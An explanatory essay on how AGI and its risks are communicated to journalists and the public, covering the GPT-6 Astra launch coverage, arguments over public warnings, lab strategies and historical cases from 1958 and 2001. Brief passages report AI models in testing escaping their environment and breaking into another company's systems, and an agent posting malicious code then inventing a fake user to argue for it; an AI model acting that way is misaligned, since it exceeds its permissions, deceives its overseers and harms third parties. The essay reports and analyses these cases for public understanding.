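# How AI researchers explain AGI and its risks to journalists and the public

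## Who tells the public about AGI, and by what means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In 2001, people explaining AGI had no working example to show the public. The Singularity Institute, a small American research group, had only a theory of how to make such a machine safe. In late 2022, the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use on the web.

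Both organisations wanted outsiders to take AGI seriously, but one had only essays, while the other had something people could try. It is unclear how much that difference matters. If people can learn about AGI from a good explanation, organisations that build advanced AI or study its risks have reason to write press releases, brief reporters and pay for plain-language guides. If people learn mostly from machines they have used or watched, this work may do little before the machines exist, and perhaps not much afterwards.

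### One word, several thresholds

Researchers have never agreed on where AGI begins. METR's *AGI*, a background paper from an organisation that tests AI models, gives a 1997 definition of AGI as systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a series of levels and placed the chatbots of the time at the lowest, "Emerging AGI". In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, instead defines AGI by learning, as a system that could pick up any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

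OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer, tied Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI, so the two companies needed a definition that a lawyer could check. According to press reports that Willison (2026) pieced together in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, they defined AGI as systems able to earn the early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* retells this but gives the $100 billion as revenue instead of profit.

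The trouble this causes for reporters was clear in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told journalists he thought "we're there". ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that he was confident people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI came years ago, with the first models that could handle language. A reporter who asks all four whether Astra is AGI will get two yeses and two noes, and will likely report a disagreement about what the model can do. Part of the disagreement is about that, but much of it is about what "AGI" means. *Definitional alignment before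 capability alignment* (2026) makes the same point about the dispute over a 2023 claim that a model showed "sparks" of AGI, in which people largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

*Superintelligence*, a separate idea from AGI, means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Agüera y Arcas complains to Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. He treats generality and level of skill as two different scales. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A reader who confuses the two scales may take "AGI has arrived" to mean that machines now outthink everyone, though almost nobody who makes the claim means that.

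*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. People tend to leave out the second part. The best-known public statement on the subject, published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, opens "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names no other outcome. But METR's list of dangers includes people passively giving up oversight to AI systems, without anyone dying. Someone who has only heard about extinction could reasonably think that if humans survive, the warning was wrong.

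### From a test result to a headline

Astra's launch on 3 September 2026 is a good case for tracing how one finding got from the people who measured it to members of the public who saw it only briefly online.

The finding came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested Astra with two *harnesses*, the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it carries over from one step to the next. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the plain harness that ARC Prize offers every company, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize published both scores, defended them as answers to different questions, and added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

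OpenAI used only some of these results in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. The 99.9% appears near the top. A table further down compares it with 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was scored with the plain harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that its own harness "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". The 62.7% does not appear in the post. OpenAI quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt on the "meaningful step change" that Astra represents, but left out the sentence about AGI.

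Less flattering results also got less space in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra than in the model's *system card*, the document in which a laboratory reports a model's tests, abilities and risks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has some 28 pages on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. The launch post has one paragraph on the decline in monitorability, a long way down.

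Reporters had seen some of this beforehand. Companies often send journalists material under *embargo*, which means the journalist gets it early and promises not to publish before a set hour. OpenAI also held a closed briefing on the day. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), on the trade site VentureBeat, and *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), on Axios, went online seven seconds apart. An embargo gives reporters time to read, but they read a draft. Franzen's article gives the draft's ARC-AGI-3 score, 98.6%. That matches ARC Prize's result for Astra at its maximum reasoning setting, so OpenAI probably just switched later to the best run at any setting. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported for Fortune that the post kept changing after it was published.

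Both reporters included a fair amount of the uncertainty in their articles. Franzen warned that the score wasn't straightforward to compare with other models' scores. Fried reported Brockman's hedge ("I think it might be about this model") and, near the end, the monitorability problem. But neither headline has room for these caveats, and both lead with Brockman's closing line from the briefing. In most newsrooms, an editor makes the final decision on the headline and considers what people will click.

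It also became hard to tell who was making the claim. Fried's headline attributes the phrase to OpenAI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote in Android Authority that the company wasn't officially calling Astra AGI and that its president was speaking for himself. A few hours after the launch, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, drew on other outlets' reports and quoted Brockman leaving it "up to the reader to decide", but her headline omits that qualification.

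People can post on social media without anyone else editing what they write. Brockman wrote that ARC-AGI-3 "is now saturated", without mentioning a harness. A few days later, Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Fox Business covered his post under the headline *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026), which did not mention any test result.

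Corrections followed more slowly. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gave both scores, and in it The Next Web admitted that its own launch story had reported 99.9% against 7.8% without the caveat. The like-for-like comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, is still an enormous jump. Every figure in this chain was a real score, but as the claim spread it lost first the test conditions, then the speaker's hedges, and then the distinction between his opinion and his company's position. One launch is weak evidence for a general pattern, and this one drew far more scrutiny than most.

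### Who speaks, and what they get out of it

Laboratories have the most obvious stake, because a launch brings customers, recruits and investors. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that OpenAI raises capital on the promise of AGI while its chief executive, Sam Altman, questions whether the term is useful. Altman has lately called it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. Declaring AGI could also have had contractual consequences for OpenAI. Under terms agreed in October 2025, an expert panel would have reviewed any such declaration, and its agreement would have ended some of Microsoft's rights early. As Willison reads it, that clause ended in April 2026, so those consequences no longer applied when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later.

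Company heads speak for their firms even when they sound like commentators. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* criticizes Nvidia's chief executive for making a claim that serves his business. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Huang had already announced AGI once that year. This doesn't make him wrong, but he would have had the same commercial reason to say AGI had arrived if it hadn't.

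Academics such as Walsh have no model to sell, but they gain standing and sometimes funding. Reporters on deadline value them for being quotable, which rewards vivid remarks over careful ones. Government safety institutes and independent testers want influence over how companies test and release models. They often depend on those companies for early access, which may make them reluctant to criticise. ARC Prize also has a test to promote, with "AGI" in its name. Campaign groups want laws, members and donations, and a frightening story that gets noticed can help them more than an accurate but dull one. Researchers who used the term "AGI" before the companies did want to reclaim it. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which the AGI Society published with a link for press enquiries, objects that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

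People can now also ask a chatbot what AGI is, which they couldn't do in 2001. The explanation then comes from an AI product itself. *Exploring Engagement With Complex Information* (Taddicken, Greussing and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots as go-betweens that turn specialist knowledge into ordinary language, usually without making clear where an answer came from or how certain it is.

### Three accounts of how people come to understand

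The oldest account holds that people doubt or ignore scientists because they lack facts, and that supplying the facts fixes this. Its critics named it the *deficit model*. Applied to AGI, it predicts that a clear explanation will raise people's knowledge and that their opinions will then move towards those of researchers, although researchers disagree and the model doesn't specify which ones. It also predicts that explanation can work before a working system exists, so the essays of 2001 would have been sufficient if enough people had read them. It would count against the model if people learned what AGI means, passed a quiz on it, and kept their earlier opinions.

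Another account focuses on news coverage. *Framing* means emphasizing one aspect of a subject over another, for instance presenting AI as a threat to jobs rather than as a threat of extinction. If people absorb frames, two groups given the same facts in different frames should come away worried about different things, and shifts in coverage should come before shifts in opinion. The volume of coverage should instead affect *salience*, which is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about. A person can easily accept a frame without ranking the issue highly, for example by agreeing that AI could end humanity but worrying much more about paying rent.

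On the third account, people learn about AI from working systems, by using them or watching them. If so, a product should move the public more than decades of argument, and users should differ from non-users who follow the same news. Users' understanding should also be lopsided, because someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails learns that it is handy and sometimes wrong, but learns nothing about losing control of a much stronger system. Watching a system misbehave might teach them about that risk. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But hardly anyone saw this happen, and people instead read about it in accounts framed by someone else.

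The three accounts are hard to distinguish in practice. ChatGPT gave millions of people a system to use, and it also led to extensive media coverage and many explainers. If opinion changed afterwards, any of the three accounts could explain it.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this question. An argument for or against publicity shows what follows from its premises, which must be checked separately. A historical case can prove that something is possible, such as a group with no working system making the front page, but people remember the striking cases and forget the rest. *Content analysis*, which means counting themes, sources and tone in a defined set of texts by fixed rules, shows what was available to readers but not what they made of it. Surveys measure beliefs but are poor at establishing causes. In a Danish survey that Taddicken and colleagues summarise, trust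 linked people's technical understanding of generative AI to their belief in what it told them, but a single survey can't establish whether understanding led to trust or the other way round. Controlled experiments can, because researchers decide at random who sees which message. Two German experiments in the same collection found that framing had modest effects on how people judged AI as a communicator of science. However, an effect measured minutes after reading may not last. Before-and-after studies capture real events at full scale, but many other things happen in the same months that could also explain a change.

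## The arguments over whether AI organisations should address the public

### The case for speaking

Most arguments for press work on AGI use some version of these premises:

1. Governments pass strong rules on AI only when many voters care about the subject.
2. Journalists will cover AI whether or not researchers help them.
3. If researchers stay silent, reporters will rely on the companies that have the most to sell.
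4. People who get a prepared explanation understand the subject better than they otherwise would.

The conclusion is that organisations that study or build advanced AI should brief reporters and publish plain explanations. People who argue this way rarely state the fourth premise, but they need it, because without it more press work could just increase confusion.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, relies on the first premise. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI argues that elected politicians want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely as more of the public calls for it. It thinks targeting politicians alone would be expensive and probably not enough, partly because some of them can't check the technical claims.

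Events in late 2026 fit this premise but don't establish it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California unveiled proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, after two months of loud public warnings. But they trace the latest alarm to a technical report suggesting that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's own research. They say this alarm was spreading in "AI policy circles", so the politicians may have been listening to specialists rather than voters.

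The second premise seems better supported. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, resigned over fears that AI will wipe out humanity, and the BBC and others covered it. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) complains that Coxon gave little detail about how this would happen and that very few journalists pressed for any. Jones also objects that journalists repeated round numbers, such as Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, so this example also fits the third premise.

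These premises call for different kinds of work. An organisation that accepts only the second and third should answer reporters' questions well, and doesn't need to alarm anyone. Because a legislature won't act if a well-informed public ranks AI twelfth among its problems, an organisation that accepts the first has a reason to worry people, though the most worrying message may not be the most informative.

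### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that simplification misleads. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses *The Lord of the Rings* to explain how slowly politics moves. Two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a wise but ponderous tree, to defend his forest against an army that is felling it, and Treebeard needs a whole day to say hello. The comparison quickly conveys the mismatch in speed. But it can mislead, because the hobbits aren't helping to fell the forest, whereas Amodei, as Anthropic's chief executive, helps to set the pace he describes.

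Those in favour of addressing the public usually reply that someone will simplify the subject anyway, so it should be someone who understands it in detail. MIRI planned to write a short book for general readers and put the complications in a detailed online reference, but only readers who go on to the reference will see them.

Warning the public about AI may also speed up its development. Saying that AI could end civilisation implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and investors and engineers may act on that implication. A reputation for caution can have a similar effect. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because they knew of some responsible practice there. He presents this recruiting advantage as a way to get rivals to copy the practice. But the same reputation brings staff to a company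 that builds ever stronger models, and he concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

Song-Chun Zhu, who heads the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at Peking University, thinks the American account of AGI already feeds a boom. He told Economic View, an outlet of a Chinese state-run news agency, that the race is also a struggle for "control of the narrative". Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, reports his argument that Americans present data, computing power and chips as barriers no other country can cross. As a result, he says, people elsewhere lose confidence and invest cautiously, while international capital flows to the United States and pays for the research that widens the gap.

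Zhu wants China to do more to popularise science, not for researchers to keep quiet. He wants people to see general AI as "a grand scientific and social project" and stop equating it with bigger models. He has a stake in this because he promotes a rival approach that needs less data, and he has introduced his own test for general AI. He gives no figures linking the American story to flows of capital. Eight days after the interview appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it said it had trained cheaply, and American chip shares soon fell steeply. The fall fits Zhu's view that those prices rested partly on a story, but they fell only in response to a working system.

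One can argue that explaining AGI to the public now adds very little to the investment boom. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and a charity's leaflet won't change that valuation much. The worry that explainers would feed a boom was stronger when few investors had heard of AGI.

Another objection is that addressing the public can damage an organisation's credibility. Several people advised MIRI's communications manager to stay within the range of respectable opinion and not use up credibility on "being weird". Jones thinks the damage has already happened, because the industry has raised alarms for years and "none of that has come to pass". Some of Jones's argument is out of date. Jones wrote in October that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that trains a more powerful successor by itself. By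 November, reports from inside Anthropic and OpenAI showed AI speeding up the companies' research, though not yet doing it alone. Jones's list of failed predictions also includes Bill Gates's on the end of spam and Elon Musk's on reaching Mars, which were promises rather than warnings.

The point about crying wolf still holds after these corrections, and it applies even if Hubinger's 10% is right. There would then be a 90% chance that AI will not kill people on that scale by 2036, in which case most people will remember the warning as a mistake. Anyone who warns about an unlikely disaster faces this problem. They can reduce it by stating the odds clearly and naming smaller events that should happen first if the warning is sound.

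In autumn 2026 the critics focused on conflicts of interest. Coxon's resignation post included the line "This is not a marketing stunt". In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) answers that a warning can be sincere and still advertise the product. Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argues that only an immensely powerful technology could justify the money OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) likewise argues that tales of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors.

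Serazio's own research partly undercuts this. Serazio found themes such as empowerment and efficiency in more than seventy television commercials for AI. In paid advertising, companies seem to promote AI's help with book clubs and fan letters and leave out existential risk.

A share prospectus is a better test of the claim, because investors are the people the warnings are supposedly meant to impress. Anthropic told them in October that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound like a normal company. If fear sold shares, one would expect Anthropic to have written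 more about the risk. But American shareholders can sue over risks that a company hid, so Anthropic's lawyers had reason to include such a passage whatever its executives believed. The prospectus is therefore weak evidence of either salesmanship or sincerity.

The best reply to the objection that AI companies have a conflict of interest is to grant it and look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting them. People with no AI product to sell give the same warning. The Singularity Institute was working on AGI safety in 2001, long before the AI industry took its present form, which counts against Ball's claim in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that extinction is a story the industry imposed.

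Companies can also show that they mean a warning by giving something up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone. Losing six weeks is a real sacrifice if, as Amodei says, American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was also good publicity less than two weeks after the share sale.

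### Rival strategies

MIRI has the bluntest strategy. It wants the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide, and it expects ordinary politics to reduce any weaker demand to useless compromises. So it tells people that building misaligned, smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone, "including their children". MIRI argues that other groups already use the diplomatic version, often while agreeing with it in private, that audiences notice when someone is managing them, and that such a large demand makes no sense to people who haven't heard the full reason for it. It accepts that some people will stop inviting it.

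It also decided against building demonstrations of frightening AI, mainly because other groups were better at it. It added that the abilities it fears most "can't really be shown in a demo", and that by the time anyone can show them it will be too late. If that is right, the public can learn about these abilities in time only if someone explains them.

Readers who commented under MIRI's post disagreed over whether its case for doom can be tested, which matters to anyone explaining it. One objected that the case relies on analogies and offers no predictions that anyone could check beforehand. A defender answered that endpoints are often easier to predict than the path, just as the climate in 2100 is easier to predict than the weather in two months. Another reader replied that climate scientists also make forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit can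 say where it will appear on the way. Someone else pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci could infer from birds that human flight was possible without knowing what an aeroplane would look like. That example supports the claim that superintelligence is possible, but not the claim that it will kill everyone, which is the one MIRI wants governments to act on.

Other writers would start with harms that people already know about. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Marx considers environmental damage the greater threat. This approach is practical for reporters, who can visit a data centre and interview its neighbours. But someone who learns about water use and deepfakes may support rules that would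 do nothing about losing control of a stronger system. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, also distrust the executives' motives but warn that dismissing the danger could itself be catastrophic.

Scholars who study science and society object that in all these approaches, experts decide the message and the public receives it. Their standard example is the sociologist Brian Wynne's work with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Government scientists told the farmers that limits on selling sheep would last about three weeks, but they lasted years. The scientists had based their estimate on how fallout behaves in clay soils, and the hills were peat. They had made little use of the farmers' extensive knowledge of the land.

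These scholars want dialogue about AI in which the public also shapes the questions. Asking how to make superintelligence safe assumes that somebody will build it, and other people might first ask who wants it and who gets to decide. MIRI also encourages conversation, but it asks supporters to find out where their friends "get stuck" and help them through, so the conclusion is decided in advance. The Cumbrian example doesn't transfer perfectly, because the farmers had worked those hills for years and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence. But people do know which decisions they would refuse to hand over. Dialogue is also slow, which is a serious drawback if the danger is a year or two away.

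The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI found in most of the warnings. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool like electricity or the internet, potentially transformative but under human control, rather than as a separate species. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting them. Each has its own limit on how fast it can happen, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades. They also recommend treating AI as a normal technology. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, and that governments should instead reduce uncertainty and build resilience.

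The argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay concerns how fast a society absorbs an invention, so the many mathematical results from AI systems in late 2026 don't refute it by themselves. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research is harder to reconcile with the essay, which rejects scenarios of a sudden takeoff. That research happens inside a few companies, which don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt the tools.

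Narayanan and Kapoor's label "normal technology" has been easy to misread, like the slogans they oppose. A review in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review work they admire, praised it as a catchphrase fit for a bumper sticker and predicted that people would misinterpret it, though constructively. Within five months of the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) were explaining in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, attributes its popularity mainly to people wishing it were true. Critics of the laboratories make the same kind of argument when they say that doom sells, but neither argument bears on whether the claim it targets is correct.

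### Where laboratories and leading researchers stood in late 2026

AI laboratories sell AI while warning the public about its risks, and Amodei has given a reason for doing both, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that a successful company that builds carefully can push its rivals to copy its methods, and that sharing detailed risk analyses with the public improves society's oversight of the whole industry. On this view, the company's commercial success makes its warnings more influential.

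Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September 2026. Parekh (2026) records in *AI*, a weekly newsletter round-up, that his rivals agreed and that the president called it a hoax. In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asks for laws built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". The Axios headline, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), put the delay first and was probably the only part that many people saw.

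Other people worried about AI thought Amodei was too reassuring. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), finds it frustrating that Amodei opens with AI's promise and asserts that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, speaks for a group of forecasters who want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

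Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton addressed the public more directly. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. They spoke at the Hinton Lectures, held in a Toronto theatre and online on the evenings of 9 to 11 November. The organisers say on AI Safety Foundation's page *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* that the series brings leading safety researchers to a public audience.

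Hinton told the audience that he and his peers had long assumed smarter-than-human networks would be good. He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He compared the task to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult". Christiano used a recent incident as his example, which *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts. During a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Claude posted malicious code to a public software site. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent invented a second user to argue that the code was reasonable. Hinton's comparison is easier to remember, but it assumes that the adult wants something the child doesn't. Christiano's example is evidence that an AI can pursue something its human supervisors don't want, at least on a small scale.

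Christiano also told the Toronto audience that an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that a week later Christiano told a podcast the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He wants laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security is too weak to prevent theft, and he admits that few people share this view. Field calls Christiano a former OpenAI researcher, while Constantin mentions his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board in the headline and adds that he was speaking as a private citizen. A reader trying to allow for conflicts of interest would reach different conclusions from the two articles.

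### What one sentence can carry

The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 is a good test of the first objection because it is 22 words long. Its signatories call for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", on a level with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Altman and Amodei signed it.

Readers of the statement learn what the worst outcome is, roughly how large the signatories think the problem is, and that the signatories see it as a matter for the whole world and not just for companies. The list of names shows that some of the people building AI take the danger seriously. The word "risk" is fair, since the signatories don't claim that extinction is likely.

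| What the sentence leaves out | What a reader may wrongly conclude | What the signatories could consistently believe |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI | The chatbots of 2023 could kill everyone | The danger comes mainly from later, much stronger systems |
| How it would happen | Someone would use AI as a weapon, as in nuclear war | An AI system could also pursue aims that nobody gave it |
| How likely it is | The signatories expect extinction | The chance is 1%, or 50% |
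| What to do | The signatories want AI development to stop | Slowing down is enough, as Amodei thinks |
| Other bad outcomes | Anything short of extinction is fine | People could survive and permanently lose power |

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is probably the most misleading. It quickly conveys scale, but people already know how pandemics and nuclear war cause harm and have seen examples. Explanations of AI risk most need to cover how the harm would happen.

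The gaps also helped the statement succeed. Each extra detail would have lost signatures, because the people who signed disagree about odds, timing and remedies. The statement is good evidence that prominent researchers are worried, but it does little to explain why. A fuller sentence might read: "Many AI researchers think that future systems, much more capable than today's, could escape human control and kill people or leave them without power, but they disagree about how likely this is." This version closes most of the gaps, but it is longer and duller, and it would have been harder to get both Altman and Hinton to sign it.

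Extra detail doesn't always reach the reader, though. Christiano began his first lecture by defining a takeover as AI systems that "call the shots" and that no human could stop, any more than one person could stop the US military. He said it was "reasonably likely many people would die", and that a takeover would end human self-determination even if they lived. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes all of this at length. But according to the line under Wells's headline, AI will "probably kill most of us". Christiano had given a takeover about even odds, and only if development continues at full speed, and he had described deaths as a further possibility. He came closer to the headline's claim when he said that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability below 50%.

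### Which premises evidence can settle

Much of this dispute depends on facts that researchers could check. Polls and the record of legislation can show whether lawmakers act on AI when voters rank it highly. Content analysis can show whether reporters keep the conditions and hedges in the material they receive. Controlled experiments can test whether readers of a one-sentence warning draw the wrong conclusions listed in the table above, and whether hearing about extinction makes them care less about present harms, which must be true for Lennard's argument to hold. Researchers would have to survey the same people over several years to find out whether people lose trust when warnings seem to fail. It is hard to tell whether warnings attract investment, because new models usually come out in the same months.

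Other disagreements would remain even after all of these studies. Whether Christiano or Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI is also a factual question, but researchers can't answer it by studying the public. Nor can they use experiments to settle how much misunderstanding is acceptable to get a law passed sooner, or who should choose the questions.

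## Early cases: publicity with little or no working system, 1958 to 2015

People publicised thinking machines long before anyone had one to show. Historical cases can show what reporters saw, what they printed and who complained afterwards, but not how typical those events were or what would have happened if the organisation had kept quiet or shown a better machine. The surviving record is also uneven. The Singularity Institute's people argued on public mailing lists, so anyone can still follow their troubles with the press almost hour by hour. But those lists were full of enthusiasts, whose reactions are a poor guide to what everyone else thought.

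### The perceptron, 1958

In July 1958 the US Navy invited reporters in Washington to watch a machine learn. The Navy was paying Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, to develop the *perceptron*, an early neural network. Rosenblatt hadn't built one yet, so he simulated it on the Weather Bureau's $2 million IBM 704 computer. After about fifty attempts, the program could distinguish punched cards marked on the left from those marked on the right.

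In the form that textbooks now teach, a perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the results. It gives one answer if the total is above a threshold and another if it isn't. When it gets an example wrong, a fixed rule adjusts the weights towards the right answer. Sorting left from right is about the easiest task for a perceptron, because positive weights for one side of the card and negative weights for the other are enough. A programmer could have written down those weights in a minute, but the program found them from examples, which was new.

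The New York Times covered the event in *New Navy Device Learns by Doing* (1958). According to the article, the Navy expected its machine to be able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly. Rosenblatt suggested sending some to other planets as explorers. The first real perceptron would take about a year to build and cost about $100,000.

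The article attributes the forecasts to the Navy and to Rosenblatt. It also describes the left-right test, so anyone who read to the end could compare the forecasts with the test. Rosenblatt later blamed the press anyway. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he compared the newspapers to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and singled out an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. His complaint about that headline was fair, but the biggest promises had come from him and the Navy.

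Some of those promises have come true. Neural networks descended from the perceptron now recognise faces and translate speech, but this took more than fifty years and much larger networks. In 1969 the researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons have trouble with tasks that look easy, such as telling whether a drawing is in one piece. The Navy did have a working system of a kind, but a reporter who had watched it sort cards had no way to judge whether speech translation was two years away or sixty.

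### "Call me when you have running code", April 2001

The Singularity Institute took its name from the *Singularity*, which its members defined as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Before the institute existed, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky planned how to publicise the idea in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999). He proposed to start with programmers and science-fiction readers, through outlets such as the website Slashdot and the magazine Analog, and guessed that a thousand people had to read a piece to yield one useful recruit. He would approach Wired and the rest of Silicon Valley later, once he could point to a reputable organisation. Ideally, the wider public wouldn't hear about the idea at all, and his wish list included "no fad television programs about the Singularity". But he expected that somebody else would spread the idea if he didn't.

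The plan also relied on programmers adopting a new language and AI tools for finding bugs, and on an industry forming around them. By April 2001 Yudkowsky had set much of this aside, and none of the software existed.

In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced the institute's treatise on 18 April. It was 740 kilobytes of text, probably more than 100,000 words, on how to build an AI that would stay benevolent as it became more intelligent. He said this version was for comment and was not the official launch, and he asked people to check its list of common questions before writing in. The section headed "The secret actual definition of Friendliness" came more than 500 kilobytes into the text.

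Wired News published McCullagh (2001), *Making HAL Your Pal*, at two o'clock the next morning. The article describes Yudkowsky as a 21-year-old who had skipped high school and college, called himself a genius and scored 1410 on his SATs. It quotes an essay in which he sided with the Singularity against humanity: "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." It also reports that he once thought there was a 5% chance that another researcher's program was about to change human existence forever. The article gives one paragraph to the danger that a sufficiently smart computer might decide it doesn't need people, and one line to the remedy of building friendliness into the AI as surely as genes are built into us. It prints in full the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science-fiction stories.

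McCullagh also asked computer scientists for their opinions. One well-known researcher, whom he didn't name, replied, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy of the University of Washington wasn't concerned, because he thought making a system reasonably intelligent would be so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy.

These two dismissals are quite different, though a reader would probably take them as the same. The anonymous researcher wouldn't discuss the problem without a program. Halevy gave a reason, and the institute partly agreed with him. Its short explainer, *What is Friendly AI?*, estimated that making an AI friendly would take little effort compared with creating AI in the first place. Halevy and the institute disagreed about whether anyone needed to start early. That disagreement would have made a better article than the SAT score,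 but the reporter would have needed more than a day to write it, and readers would have needed some patience.

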